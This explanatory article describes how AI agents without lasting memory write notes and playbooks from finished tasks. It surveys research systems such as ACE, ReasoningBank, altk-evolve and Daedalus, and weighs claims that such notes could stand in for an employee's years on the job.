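# Agent-written memories and playbooks as a substitute for job tenure

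## How AI agents without lasting memory carry experience forward

Agent-written memories are notes that an AI agent makes about its finished work for use in later attempts at similar work. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads a task, takes a step such as running a search or filling in a form, reads the result and chooses the next step. Most agents begin each run, meaning one attempt at one task, with nothing from earlier runs, and the notes are meant to make up for that. Some researchers and companies hope that if the notes accumulate and stay accurate, they might eventually do for an agent what years in a job do for an employee.

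The lack of lasting memory is easy to see in long projects. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, repeats the company's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no knowledge of the previous shift. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, imagines a debugging assistant that relearns the layout of the same codebase every Monday and then retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

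### Weights, context window and memory store

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The developer normally leaves the weights unchanged after that, so answering requests does not alter the model. The text it receives changes from one request to the next. The context window is the text a model can read at once, and during a run it holds the instructions, the task, and the agent's actions and their results so far. The full record of all this is the run's trajectory. The next run starts with a new context window. The agent can still explain what an expense claim is, because general knowledge is stored in the weights, but it no longer has whatever it learned about one company's expense claims.

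An agent without lasting memory is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one run to the next unless something outside the model stores it and gives it back. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, test a strict version in which the stateless agent gets a new session and an empty workspace for every task, while the stateful agent resumes its old session with its files and history. Agents in ordinary use seldom start this empty. A coding agent's earlier edits remain in the project for the next run to read, though the reasons for them and the fixes that failed first usually do not.

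One remedy is to keep updating the model's weights after deployment, which is continual learning in the strict sense. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for avoiding this: further training takes a lot of computation, it can damage the model's other abilities, and the owners of the strongest models do not release their weights.

Another remedy is to put every old trajectory into the context window. However, space is limited, and models recall information less accurately as the window fills, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. The company attributes this partly to the architecture, which relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other, so that n tokens make n² pairs. Including every trajectory also costs more. In *Grounding Agent Memory*, a Microsoft study, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 40 questions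 about one database. The agent read 5.42 million tokens over the series with all earlier trajectories in the window, compared with 2.13 million when it looked up short notes on demand.

Those notes sat in a memory store, meaning the files or database in which a system keeps notes between runs. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, prompts and memory, connects the store to the agent. Anthropic's *Memory tool* is a plain example: a directory of files that Claude can create, read, update and delete, and that persists from one session to the next. Suresh and colleagues write the arrangement as a formula, which, leaving out the agent's tools, comes to this:

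$$\tau_i = A_\theta\big(S_i,\ R(M_{i-1})\big)$$

The agent A, with weights θ, works on the i-th task Sᵢ using what the retrieval step R selects from the memory store Mᵢ₋₁, and produces the trajectory τᵢ. The system then updates the store to Mᵢ. Because the weights θ stay the same across tasks, anything the agent gains from experience has to be in the store.

### Three expense claims

A hypothetical company uses an agent to file staff expenses. The agent reads the receipts, fills in the finance system's form and submits it.

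In its first run, the agent claims a train fare for someone in the Research department. The finance system rejects the claim because it lacks a cost code, which only Research must give, although the form marks the field as optional. The agent finds the code for the traveller's project in a budget spreadsheet on the shared drive and resubmits the claim, which goes through. Before the run ends, the scaffold prompts the agent to record anything worth keeping, and it writes: "Research claims need a cost code, even though the form marks the field optional." This is a lesson, a short note on what to do or avoid next time.

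A note's usefulness depends heavily on what the agent leaves out. "Enter code 4417" would have accurately recorded what worked, but it would be wrong for the next traveller on a different project. Suresh and colleagues instruct their note-writing agent to store reusable facts and procedures and skip the answers to particular tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar example from programming, in which an agent that has failed three times on one problem stores a general reminder to check for empty inputs.

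A second Research claim arrives a week later. The scaffold searches the store for relevant notes and places the lesson in the context window. Retrieval is the process of choosing which stored notes to show the agent for a given task. The agent now looks for a code before it submits, so the claim isn't rejected. The lesson doesn't include the spreadsheet's location, so the agent still has to search for it, then adds another note: "Research cost codes are in the budget spreadsheet, listed by project." If the claim had come from Sales, good retrieval would have left out the Research lesson.

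That night a maintenance job combines the two notes into one entry and deletes the originals. Merging, correcting and pruning stored notes is called consolidation, or dreaming at some companies. Consolidation can also turn many cases into a rule. Du describes a customer-support agent that has handled hundreds of returns and condenses them into a policy on who qualifies for an express replacement. Du warns that this step usually relies on hand-written rules or periodic summaries by a model, both of which are fragile and hard to validate.

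In the third run, the agent reads the merged entry, goes straight to the spreadsheet and files a correct claim on the first attempt. The model itself has not changed since the first run, so if someone deletes the entry, the agent can repeat its original mistake in the fourth.

By the fiftieth run, the store might hold lessons about a dozen departments, foreign currencies and lost receipts. These lessons form a playbook once a person or the agent has organised them and the scaffold places them in the context window to guide a run. Coding agents use something similar, an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which they read when they start work on a project.

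Systems differ in which agent writes the notes and where the notes are kept. Suresh and colleagues let the working agent read the store but not change it; a separate agent examines the finished trajectory and edits the notes. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns robots, splits the notes at the end of each task. General knowledge goes into MEMORY.md, and lessons about a tool, such as how a grasp fails, go into that tool's own file. Coding agents have less need for tool files, because a text-search command does the same thing every time.

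Any such arrangement also makes errors last longer. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that an assistant that forgets each exchange can make a mistake without carrying it forward. If the expense agent had concluded from its one rejection that every department needs a cost code, it would have kept looking for codes that Sales does not have until something corrected the note.

### Experience, user profiles and summaries

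Researchers use "memory" loosely. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) sorts it by function into three kinds. Factual memory is an agent's record of its users and surroundings, experiential memory holds what it has learned from past attempts so that it can do better at later ones, and working memory holds the material it is using in the current task.

A note that a certain employee wants reimbursement in euros belongs in a user profile. It makes the agent more convenient for that employee but does little to help it file claims better. According to *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026), much of the research on agent memory began with such profiles because it grew out of conversational assistants. Extracting reusable skills, workflows and playbooks from tasks is a separate line of work. The two kinds of memory can overlap, since the cost-code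 rule is both a fact about the finance system and a piece of know-how, and it fits under either heading in Hu and colleagues' scheme. For a comparison with job experience, the useful test is whether a note improves later work.

Summaries within a run are easier to set apart. When a long task nearly fills the context window, many agents summarise what has happened and continue in a new window that starts from the summary, which Anthropic calls compaction. An agent may also keep notes in a file as it works. Anthropic describes Claude playing a Pokémon game over thousands of steps, keeping tallies and maps and reading them back after each reset. Both techniques help an agent continue a single job. The expense agent might need them to process a claim with 300 receipts, but it could finish that claim without having learned anything for the next one.

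Agents can use the same file format for notes on a task in progress and for lessons meant for later tasks, which is partly why people confuse the two. Lessons are much harder to get right because they have to hold for tasks the agent has not yet seen, while notes only have to make sense for the current task.

### Origins in 2023

The main techniques appeared within a few months of one another in 2023. In March, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (*Reflexion*, 2023) had agents store written critiques of their own failed attempts, usually keeping one to three. An agent then retried the same task with those critiques in its context window and its weights unchanged. Over repeated trials, it completed 130 of 134 simulated household chores. Because the agent was retrying the same chores, this result does not show whether the critiques would help with different ones.

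*Generative Agents* (2023) followed in April, with 25 characters in a simulated town, each of which stored a stream of observations, reflections and plans. A character's whole history could not fit into the context window, so the system scored each memory for recency, importance and relevance and retrieved those with the highest scores. The model rated importance from 1 to 10, giving tidying a room a 2 and asking someone on a date an 8. The project aimed for believable behaviour and did not measure whether characters got better at their jobs. It is relevant to agents that do real work because of its retrieval method.

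Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, stored working programs for the game Minecraft in a searchable library, adding each one only after a check that it had done its job. They then put their agent into a new world with an empty inventory and set it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. It succeeded in all twelve attempts. Without the library it succeeded in eleven, and took more steps on average for every task. AutoGPT, a different agent, failed all twelve attempts on its own but succeeded in four when given the library. The numbers are small, but they show that stored experience can pass from one agent to another, which is hard to do with a person's experience.

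ExpeL followed in August, storing past attempts together with a list of general insights. The model could add an insight, edit it, or vote it up or down. Each insight started with a score of two and was removed when its score reached zero. Unlike Reflexion, ExpeL applied what it had gathered to tasks it had never tried, with only one attempt at each. Zhao and colleagues compare this to a student who works through practice problems and then sits the exam. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, see the same progression across the field, from preserving trajectories, to correcting them, to drawing rules from many of them at once.

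### The comparison with tenure

Tenure is the time an employee has spent with one employer and, by extension, the gains in performance that come with it. Employers expect a new hire to be slow at first and to improve for months, and they accept the slow start for the sake of the later work. A new member of a finance team learns which fields on the form matter, which rules nobody enforces and whom to call when a claim gets stuck.

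A stateless agent does not improve with experience. Its hundredth run resembles its first, apart from chance and differences between the tasks. In the Microsoft test, the agent without memory averaged 8.8 database queries per question, against 5.6 for the agent with notes. Suresh and colleagues attribute the reduction to structure that the agent with notes no longer had to rediscover.

Still, on its first run the agent already has a broader knowledge of bookkeeping, programming and office routine in its weights than most new hires bring on their first day. It lacks knowledge of the particular workplace. Economists use the term firm-specific human capital for skill and knowledge that raise a worker's output at one employer but not elsewhere. The cost-code rule is purely firm-specific, and it fits on one line.

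Other benefits of years in a job may not carry over to a text file. A clerk who has handled thousands of claims may notice that one looks odd without being able to say why, and colleagues in another department may do that clerk a favour because they have worked together for a decade. Even the knowledge an agent keeps may help less than expected. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, agents that carried their experience from one machine-learning task to the next found good solutions sooner, but did not consistently end with better ones.

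## How an agent turns finished tasks into lessons and a playbook

The expense agent's experience reached its later runs in five steps: capturing the run, judging the outcome, writing a lesson, consolidating it and delivering it. Most systems of this kind follow the same cycle but carry out the steps differently, which affects what kind of knowledge they keep.

Four recent systems cover much of the range of methods. *Agentic Context Engineering*, or ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), builds one long playbook through small additions. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores short strategies and shows the agent only those from the most similar past task. IBM's altk-evolve, described in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), merges equivalent lessons and counts how many went into each. In *Daedalus* (Edy, Conti and colleagues, 2026),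 an agent invents its own practice tasks.

Much of the evidence comes from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps such as email, payments and music. The agent writes code that calls the apps' APIs (the commands one program uses to operate another), and a program then checks the result.

### Capturing the run

altk-evolve can collect trajectories in three ways. It can record the calls an agent makes to its model, import logs from a monitoring system, or let the agent hand over its own record when it finishes. This sounds like plumbing, but it can fail without anyone noticing. In CUGA, one of IBM's assistants, one path through the code never called the function that writes to memory. No error appeared, and an evaluation on 50 tasks found no significant benefit. Jayaram and colleagues later discovered that the store had not grown at all during the test.

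A designer also has to decide which runs to learn from. ACE can work through a set of training tasks up to five times before deployment, or it can learn on the job by updating its playbook after attempting each new task. ReasoningBank learns only on the job, so its agent starts with an empty store. ReasoningBank saves the original trajectory with the lessons, so a person can trace a doubtful lesson back to the run it came from.

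### Judging the outcome

To learn from a run, a system needs a signal of whether the run succeeded. On AppWorld, a checking program provides it. altk-evolve uses the program's result, rather than the agent's own account, to label each lesson as evidence from a success or a failure. ACE can use test reports and even the correct solution during training. Without them, it relies on signals such as whether the agent's code ran.

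Few workplaces have such a checker, and Jayaram and colleagues note that production logs rarely contain an authoritative verdict. The finance system rejected the expense agent's claim when the cost code was missing, but it might well have accepted one with the code for the wrong project.

ReasoningBank is designed for these conditions. The model that did the task also judges whether it succeeded, based on the request, the trajectory and the final state of the web page. On a set of shopping tasks, its judgments matched the official ones 72.7% of the time. To test how much the errors mattered, Ouyang and colleagues started with the correct judgments and flipped a fixed share of them at random. The agent's success rate was similar whether the judgments were 70% or 90% accurate, and highest when all were correct.

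Random flips may be an easier test than real errors, however. A model that misunderstands a task is likely to misunderstand it again when it marks its own work, so its errors could push many lessons in the same wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues found that poor feedback could do harm when they tested ACE on FiNER, which involves tagging items in financial documents with one of 139 labels. The model scored 70.7% without a playbook. Learning on the job with the correct answers raised this to 76.7%, but learning without them lowered it to 67.3%. A wrong label produces no error message, which probably left ACE with little to learn from. On a companion test of financial calculations, ACE improved even without the answers.

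| System | Source of the verdict | What the verdict affects |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Tests and correct answers where available, otherwise signals such as whether code ran | The diagnosis of the run, and each playbook entry's record of help or harm |
| ReasoningBank | The agent's own model | Which instructions the model follows when it writes lessons |
| altk-evolve | The benchmark's evaluator | Whether a lesson counts as evidence from success or failure |
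| Daedalus | A separate model call that checks written success conditions | Whether to write a lesson, and whether to keep it |

Every later step depends on the judge's verdict. If the judge passes a failed run, the model writes a lesson explaining why the failed method was good. Consolidation may then combine that lesson with similar ones, and retrieval may supply it whenever a similar task comes up. ACE lets later runs mark an entry as harmful, but those marks also depend on verdicts.

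### Writing the lesson

ReasoningBank gives the model separate instructions for writing lessons from successes and failures. After a success, the model must analyse why the approach worked and summarise strategies that could transfer to other tasks. After a failure, it must reflect on the causes and state what would prevent a repeat. Either way, it may write at most three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content.

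Yan and Lee (2026) give an example from web browsing in Google's article *ReasoningBank*. A system that studies only successes might learn to click the "Load More" button, while one that also studies failures might learn to check which page it is on before loading more results, so that it does not scroll forever.

Adding failures to the record raised ReasoningBank's success rate on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%. It lowered the success rate of Agent Workflow Memory, an older method designed to extract routines from successful runs, from 44.4% to 42.2%. The set has 187 tasks, so these changes amount to about six tasks and four tasks respectively, which is only weak evidence that failures need their own instructions.

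ReasoningBank also prompts the model to keep its items general rather than tied to particular websites or requests. This helps lessons transfer, but it could remove the specific knowledge that a new employee lacks. For example, "Research claims need a cost code" might become "check for required fields that the form does not mark", which is true in any office but much less useful in the office that requires the code.

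The lessons in Daedalus are more specific. One is to try the user's phone number if the phone app rejects their email address at login. Daedalus writes lessons only after failures, and it does not show the lesson-writing model which success conditions the agent missed. Edy and colleagues withhold this so that the model writes guidance for similar tasks instead of a fix for a single task.

altk-evolve asks for one to three short instructions per run, from successes and failures alike. IBM has a real counterpart to the hypothetical expense agent in watsonx Orchestrate, its platform for business assistants. The assistant there tried to submit a claim with a receipt in HEIC, an image format that the system did not support, and had to convert the file and submit again. From that run, altk-evolve produced a guideline to convert unsupported receipts first. When another employee's claim arrived with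 a TIFF receipt, the assistant converted it to PDF and submitted once. This is a single example with different inputs, but it shows a lesson carrying over from one file format to another.

### Why ACE avoids rewriting its playbook

The simplest way to keep a store tidy is to have a model rewrite it after every task. Zhang and colleagues identify two problems with this. One is brevity bias, where systems that refine their own instructions tend to drift towards short, generic advice. They cite earlier work on generating software tests, in which repeated refinement kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected".

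The other is context collapse, in which a model told to rewrite a long text shortens it drastically and loses most of its content. Their example is an agent on AppWorld using Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its whole memory at each step. After 60 steps, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later, the memory was down to 122 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

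This is a single case, but the drop is too large to dismiss easily. The percentages fit AppWorld's standard test set of 168 tasks, which would mean 112 successes before the collapse, 96 after it and 107 without memory. Jayaram and colleagues repeated identical runs on the same set and treat differences of less than about five tasks as noise. The loss of 16 tasks is well above that threshold, but the five-task advantage of the full memory over no memory is borderline.

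ACE divides the work among three roles so that no model has to reproduce the whole playbook. In the main experiments, the same model filled all three roles.

The Generator attempts the task with the playbook in its context window and indicates which entries were useful or misleading. The Reflector studies the trajectory and any feedback to identify the error, its root cause, the correct approach and the insight to remember. It also tags each entry the Generator used, marking it helpful, harmful or neutral. The Reflector's instructions include an example in which an agent has to total some payments between roommates. The agent searches the payment descriptions for words like "rent" and arrives at 79, when the correct total is 1,068. The Reflector concludes that the agent used the wrong source and should have identified the roommates from the phone's contact list.

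The Curator compares this insight with the existing playbook and writes only what is missing. In the roommate example, it writes an instruction for the "strategies and hard rules" section to look up relationships in the phone's contacts. Ordinary code, not a model, then inserts the entry into the playbook.

Each entry has an identifier, two counters for how often it has proved helpful or harmful, and short content, such as a strategy, a fact about the domain or a common mistake. When the Reflector tags an entry, the code updates its counter and leaves the text unchanged. ACE removes duplicates by comparing the entries' embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It can do this after every update or only when the playbook no longer fits in the context window.

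The design preserves bad entries along with good ones. The published instructions give the Curator only one operation, ADD, so it can write a better rule but cannot delete the old rule that the new one contradicts. Removing duplicates does not solve this, because a wrong entry may not resemble any other entry in the playbook.

Zhang and colleagues argue that playbooks can be long because language models, unlike people, can pick out what is relevant from a lot of detail. They accept that some tasks need only a short playbook, such as the arithmetic puzzle Game of 24, for which a single reusable rule may be enough.

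### Merging lessons and counting support

altk-evolve does merge entries, under a strict condition. It groups lessons with similar embeddings and asks a model to combine two of them only if following one would amount to following the other. "Request every page of results" and "keep loading pages until none are left" could become one guideline. A lesson about pages and a lesson about passwords could not.

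Each resulting guideline has a support count, the number of original lessons that went into it. The system checks that these counts add up to the number of lessons it started with, and any lesson that the model overlooks passes through unchanged. If the guidelines are numbered 1 to G and guideline g has support s, then

$$\sum_{g=1}^{G} s_g = N$$

where N is the number of original lessons.

In IBM's main experiment, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 290 lessons from 147 runs, about two per run. Of these, 228 came from successes and 62 from failures. Consolidation reduced the lessons to 191 guidelines. Of those, 144 had a support of one, so about half of the lessons had no equivalent among the others. The other 47 guidelines combined the remaining 146 lessons, about three each.

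Those one-off lessons seem worth keeping, even though they look like the obvious ones to cut. IBM's first consolidation prompt asked for a small set of highly relevant rules, and the model returned twelve that, according to Jayaram and colleagues, "read well". Those twelve gave DeepSeek less than a third of the improvement that the full 191 did, which supports the warning about brevity bias. Much of the useful knowledge people gain in a job also concerns situations that come up once a year.

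A support count shows how often the agent reached a conclusion, not whether the conclusion is right. One guideline about reading pages of results had a high support count but was wrong, and a person had to fix it. An early version of the consolidation code also lost the counts, because it rebuilt each merged guideline from a fixed list of fields that did not include support. IBM now tests for this automatically because its delivery step relies on the count.

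ReasoningBank appends new items without merging them. Ouyang and colleagues chose this to keep the experiment simple, and they suggest merging and forgetting as future improvements.

### Delivering lessons to the next run

ACE places the entire playbook in the context window. altk-evolve can do the same with its guidelines, or it can send only a core set with a support of at least three, plus some whose original tasks resemble the current one. ReasoningBank finds the most similar past task and supplies only the items from that task. It also tells the agent to say at each step whether it will use each item, so the agent can reject a poor match.

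The evidence on how many lessons to give an agent at once is mixed. ReasoningBank's success rate on the shopping tasks was 49.7% with lessons from one past task and 44.4% with lessons from four. But in Daedalus, supplying all 65 stored lessons at the start worked better than retrieving five at each step. Three methods of choosing the five, one of them random, gave results too close to tell apart. Edy and colleagues suggest that a useful lesson often does not resemble the step where it is needed. IBM also found that the similarity between a task and its retrieved guidelines did not predict which tasks improved.

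Two differences may explain part of the conflict. The Daedalus store was short, about 3,100 tokens, and a model had already removed the overlaps, while ReasoningBank's unmerged items can repeat or contradict one another. The model also matters, since DeepSeek did best with all its guidelines and a weaker model did best with about 29 of its 199. The agent rereads the guidelines at every step, so giving DeepSeek all 191 increased its token use per task by 78%.

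### Practising on invented tasks

Daedalus generates its own training tasks, so an agent can make its first mistakes before it starts real work, and people don't have to write the tasks. After an initial survey of the environment, a model called the Explorer looks around, proposes a realistic task and completes it to show that it can be done. Another model, the Solver, then attempts the task, and a Judge compares the result with the success conditions the Explorer wrote.

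After each failure, an Extractor writes or revises a lesson and the Solver tries again from a fresh start. Daedalus keeps the lesson if the Solver then succeeds three times in a row. The Explorer adjusts the task, up to five times, if it was too easy (the Solver never fails) or too hard (the Solver fails eight times).

In one session, the Explorer asked the Solver to assign the user to every unfinished task that had no owner in a to-do app's shared projects. The Solver succeeded three times, so there was nothing to learn. The Explorer then dropped the no-owner condition. The Solver failed, received a lesson about the app's commands, and failed again because it checked only one project, where it assigned 12 tasks. The revised lesson included instructions for recognising shared projects and a warning not to finish before checking them all. On the next attempt, the Solver found two shared projects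 and correctly assigned 27 tasks, and it then succeeded twice more.

ACE, ReasoningBank and altk-evolve store a lesson on the strength of the run it came from, whereas Daedalus tries the lesson out first. The trial is less strict than it appears, though. Suppose that the Solver succeeds with probability p on every attempt and that the lesson makes no difference. After the first failure there are seven opportunities for a streak of three successes before the eighth failure ends the session, so the probability that Daedalus accepts the useless lesson is

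$$1-(1-p^3)^7$$

For a task that the Solver gets right half the time, this comes to about 61%. Edy and colleagues recognised that lessons could pass by luck and reran 81 accepted tasks with and without the lessons. The Solver succeeded in 77.0% of attempts with the lessons and 66.7% without. The lessons therefore helped on average, but the Solver could often do many of the tasks without them.

When the Explorer wrote lessons just from looking around AppWorld, the agent did worse than with no memory. With lessons from the Solver's attempts, it did better than with no memory, and testing the lessons added a smaller gain.

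At the end, Daedalus merges all the accepted lessons in a single model call, which is the kind of rewriting that ACE is built to avoid. With the store from 90 sessions, the merged version clearly outperformed the unmerged one. But the merged store from 140 sessions performed worse than the one from 90. The store had not collapsed, but the model had reworded a rule about going through complete lists and lost a little detail, and the agent began to stop after the first page of playlists or friends.

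This kind of practice requires an environment that the system can reset after every attempt and where the Explorer can complete tasks without human help. For an agent to rehearse expense claims, for example, a company would need a test copy of its finance system, and the agent could learn only the rules included in that copy.

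## The view that written notes can replace time on the job

Some researchers and AI executives think that agent-written memories and playbooks, read by steadily better models, could give employers most of what they now get from experienced staff. Hunter Jay makes the fullest case for notes in *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026), an essay on the blog *Simply Thought*. The method is "prosaic" because it relies on techniques that agents already use and doesn't need a breakthrough in updating a model's weights after deployment.

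In Jay's scheme, an agent ends each task by writing short memories, such as which language the company prefers, and longer documentation of what it did and learned. The memories go into the context window of every later run, while the documentation stays on disk until a run needs it. When the developer releases a better model, that model inherits both and starts by condensing them.

Jay also estimates how long the memories would take to fill the window. Suppose that the window holds a million tokens, that a task needs half of them, and that the agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each. The space then lasts

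$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000-500{,}000}{10\times 1{,}000}=50\ \text{days}$$

These numbers are invented, and Jay considers them close to a worst case, since most memories could simply point to the documentation. At 1,000 tokens a day the space would last 500 days, and by then a newer model might have a longer window. Sources disagree on how fast windows are growing. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the growth at 30 times a year, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in February 2026 that window lengths had stayed in roughly the same range for about two years. Cost may become a problem before space does, since even a store as small as IBM's made each task considerably more expensive.

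### What Amodei and Lambert claim

*Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". Nearly the same words appear in an interview released on 30 July, transcribed in Kantrowitz (2025), *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*. Amodei had just turned to methods that update the weights, so he was predicting that researchers would solve continual learning, not that notes would make it unnecessary.

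But earlier in the same answer, he argued that AI could transform the economy without it. He imagined ten million Nobel-level biologists who could never read a new textbook, and said they would still make a lot of breakthroughs. He also saw no technical reason why a context window could not hold 100 million words, about what a person hears in a lifetime. He said that would fill "many of the gaps", though not all.

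Amodei went further in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said an engineer might take six months to learn a codebase, whereas a model reads it into the context window and starts work. He added that customers seldom complain that Claude hasn't been at the company for a year. He described learning within the context window as similar to human learning on the job but "a little weaker and a little short term", and thought it would get AI most of the way. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase already serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have.

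In a reply to Patel in the newsletter *Interconnects*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called continual learning a "nerd snipe", a puzzle that absorbs researchers because it is so interesting. He made a bolder prediction, quoted by Transformer, that simply scaling up today's systems will produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

Of the three, only Jay relies mainly on notes that agents write for themselves. Amodei's coding example depends on people having already written down what the model needs, and Lambert's prediction covers AI systems as a whole. Evidence that models work well from a large codebase therefore supports Amodei's position more directly than Jay's.

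### Five premises

None of them sets the argument out formally, but for notes to replace time on the job, five things have to be true:

1. Most of what separates a veteran from a capable newcomer can be stated in words.
2. A model can tell which parts are worth writing down.
3. A later run can find them.
4. A run that reads them can act on them as well as if it had learned them.
5. The agent or its owners can keep the store true.

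A lesson does little good if any of the five premises fails for it. If each premise held for 90% of lessons, and the failures were independent, all five would hold for only about 59% of lessons (0.9⁵).

Whether a veteran's knowledge can be written down depends on the job. The cost-code rule is easy to write down, but a commenter on Jay's essay argued that a model could learn the rules of chess from text and still not reach the level of the best players that way. Jay replied that Claude can play an invented game badly after reading the rules, and that if it writes down its mistakes and the reasons for them, a fresh instance that reads those notes should play better. Both could be right, since notes might keep improving an agent's play and still leave it well short of a champion.

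Jay also conjectures that people may need deeply learned knowledge only because they can hold about ten things in mind at once, and that a model with a million tokens in context might manage without it. Researchers could test the premise by having veterans write down everything they can about their work, giving the text to capable newcomers, and measuring how much of the performance gap between the two groups it closes.

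Jay thinks choosing what to write is the hard part, and the main reason agent memory has worked poorly so far. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh instance would not, and predict how that instance will read a few short lines. Jay proposes training models to do this, but has not tried it. After finishing a task, the model would write notes, and new instances would use them on further tasks. Its reward would depend on all the results, with a penalty for long notes. About 89% of the further tasks would be similar to the original, 10% unrelated and 1% identical. The unrelated tasks are meant to teach models to ignore notes that don't apply, which Jay says Kimi K2.5 struggled to do.

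Even Letta, which sells agent memory systems, writes that language models are excellent at using context but "do not reliably create durable context for future tasks". Researchers could test this directly by giving one model notes written by itself, by a stronger model and by a human expert, and comparing how well it does later tasks with each set.

Notes are easier to find in Jay's scheme than in most, because the short memories are always in the context window and the agent only has to search for documentation. Jay also estimates that models read 100,000 words a second, against ten for a person, and argues that this makes reading a note more like remembering than like looking something up. However fast it reads, an agent can still fail to open the right file, so judging the scheme requires a record of which notes would have helped in each run and whether the agent saw them.

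The premise about acting on notes is the most disputed. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) cites 1981 work on novices and experts, which found that expertise changed how people represented knowledge, not just how much they had stored. If so, a novice with an expert's notes would still see the problem as a novice does. The paper does accept that written rules can carry over to new cases when an agent retrieves and follows them. To settle the matter, researchers would need to give one copy of a model a body of experience as notes, train the same experience into another copy's weights, and compare the two on unfamiliar tasks.

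Agents can fail a task even after being given the correct actions. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) reports a test by a company that sells a memory system, in which agents handled 97 simulated requests from bank customers, four times each. After every failure, the agent received the verified sequence of actions and wrote a rule from it for later attempts. Between the first and fourth attempts, Mistral Large went from 9 successes to 23, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 26 to 48. The rules clearly helped, but Mistral Large still failed about three-quarters of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 about half. The success rates alone do not show whether an agent wrote a poor rule, failed to find a good one, or found it and misapplied it.

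The premise that agents can keep their notes accurate needs the longest tests. Jay expects newer models to tidy the notes they inherit and thinks developers can train models to handle outdated notes. Demonstrating this would take months of real work in which rules change and some feedback is wrong. The bank test could not examine the effect of wrong feedback because its feedback was always right, and Tablan and colleagues point out that feedback in real workplaces can be late, missing or mistaken.

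### Advantages over a person's experience

If the premises hold, notes would also have some advantages over human experience. In an article promoting what it calls learning in token space, Letta emphasises that people can read what an agent has learned. If the expense agent has wrongly noted that every department needs a cost code, a manager can delete that line or restore last week's version of all its notes. Nobody can do this with a clerk's habits, and it is nearly as hard with a model's weights. Letta adds that today's models are too large for a company to keep a copy of the weights after every small update.

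People can read a rule without being able to tell that it is wrong. IBM's twelve polished guidelines, for example, helped much less than the longer list. Inspection works best where someone in the company already knows the right answer, and there may be few such people left after an agent has done a job for several years.

Notes also keep each customer's information separate. Letta points out that a developer that trained a shared model on everyone's work could leak one company's data to others, but training a separate model for each customer has its own drawbacks. Jay says that a company with its own trained version would have to repeat the work when the next model came out, while a text file can be loaded into the new one.

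The largest advantage of written notes may be that they can be copied. If a finance department hires 200 clerks, each has to learn about the cost code, perhaps by having a claim rejected. If it uses 200 agents, one can make the mistake and the rest can read the note. Patel believes that experience has to change the model itself, but he similarly argues that AI workers in general can read a company's whole message history in minutes and share what other copies know.

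The bank test provides some evidence that one model can use notes written by another. Tablan and colleagues gave each model the other's finished store and let it read but not write. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% with no memory to 28.9%, and Claude's rose from 24.8% to 31.4%, so the stronger model gained from the weaker one's rules. Mistral also did better with Claude's store than with its own, with which it solved about 24% of the tasks even on its last attempt. That fits Jay's belief that better models will write better notes, but each condition ran only once and the difference is small.

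The agents worked on the same 97 tasks that had produced the rules, so the result shows that a rule can still work when a different agent reads it, but is little evidence of whether it covers new kinds of work. Copying also spreads a wrong rule to all 200 agents as easily as a right one.

Finally, notes stay when a worker leaves. A clerk who resigns after ten years takes most of what they know with them, but a company can shut down an agent, or replace its model, and keep its notes. Letta, whose business would benefit, predicts that these memories will become more valuable than the models that read them. Companies can already ask departing staff to write handover notes, but an agent can write notes after every task, at little cost, and the next agent can read the whole file before it starts.

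### Equal to tenure, or good enough for most paid work

Some defenders of written notes claim that a good enough store of them does for an agent everything that years in a job do for an employee. Others make the weaker claim that notes are enough for most paid work, even if veterans remain better at some of it.

Lambert's prediction comes closest to the strong claim, though it does not depend on notes alone. Jay is more cautious, and says in a reply to a commenter that the main argument is that AI can get "most of the supposed benefits" of continual learning without theoretical breakthroughs. Amodei also defends the weaker claim. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whom Transformer quotes alongside Lambert, makes an even weaker claim, that language models would have a "transformational impact" even if they stayed at about their current level and never learned continually.

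Mowshowitz's position and Amodei's point about the biologists could both be true even if notes were useless. Suppose a new clerk gets 60% of difficult claims right and a ten-year veteran gets 90%, while an agent gets 80% without notes and 90% with them. The agent matches the veteran, but notes added only 10 points to its score, while experience added 30 to the veteran's. An employer might be satisfied with that agent, but its performance would be poor evidence for the strong claim, because most of its ability came from training.

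The strong claim requires all five premises to hold for nearly everything that veterans know, so one important skill that notes could never convey would refute it. The weaker claim requires them to hold only where the agent's general ability falls short of what an employer will pay for. Jay says it would count against the weaker claim if some jobs required several books' worth of information in view at once, with more arriving faster than context windows grow, and later models could neither condense that information nor move it into documentation.

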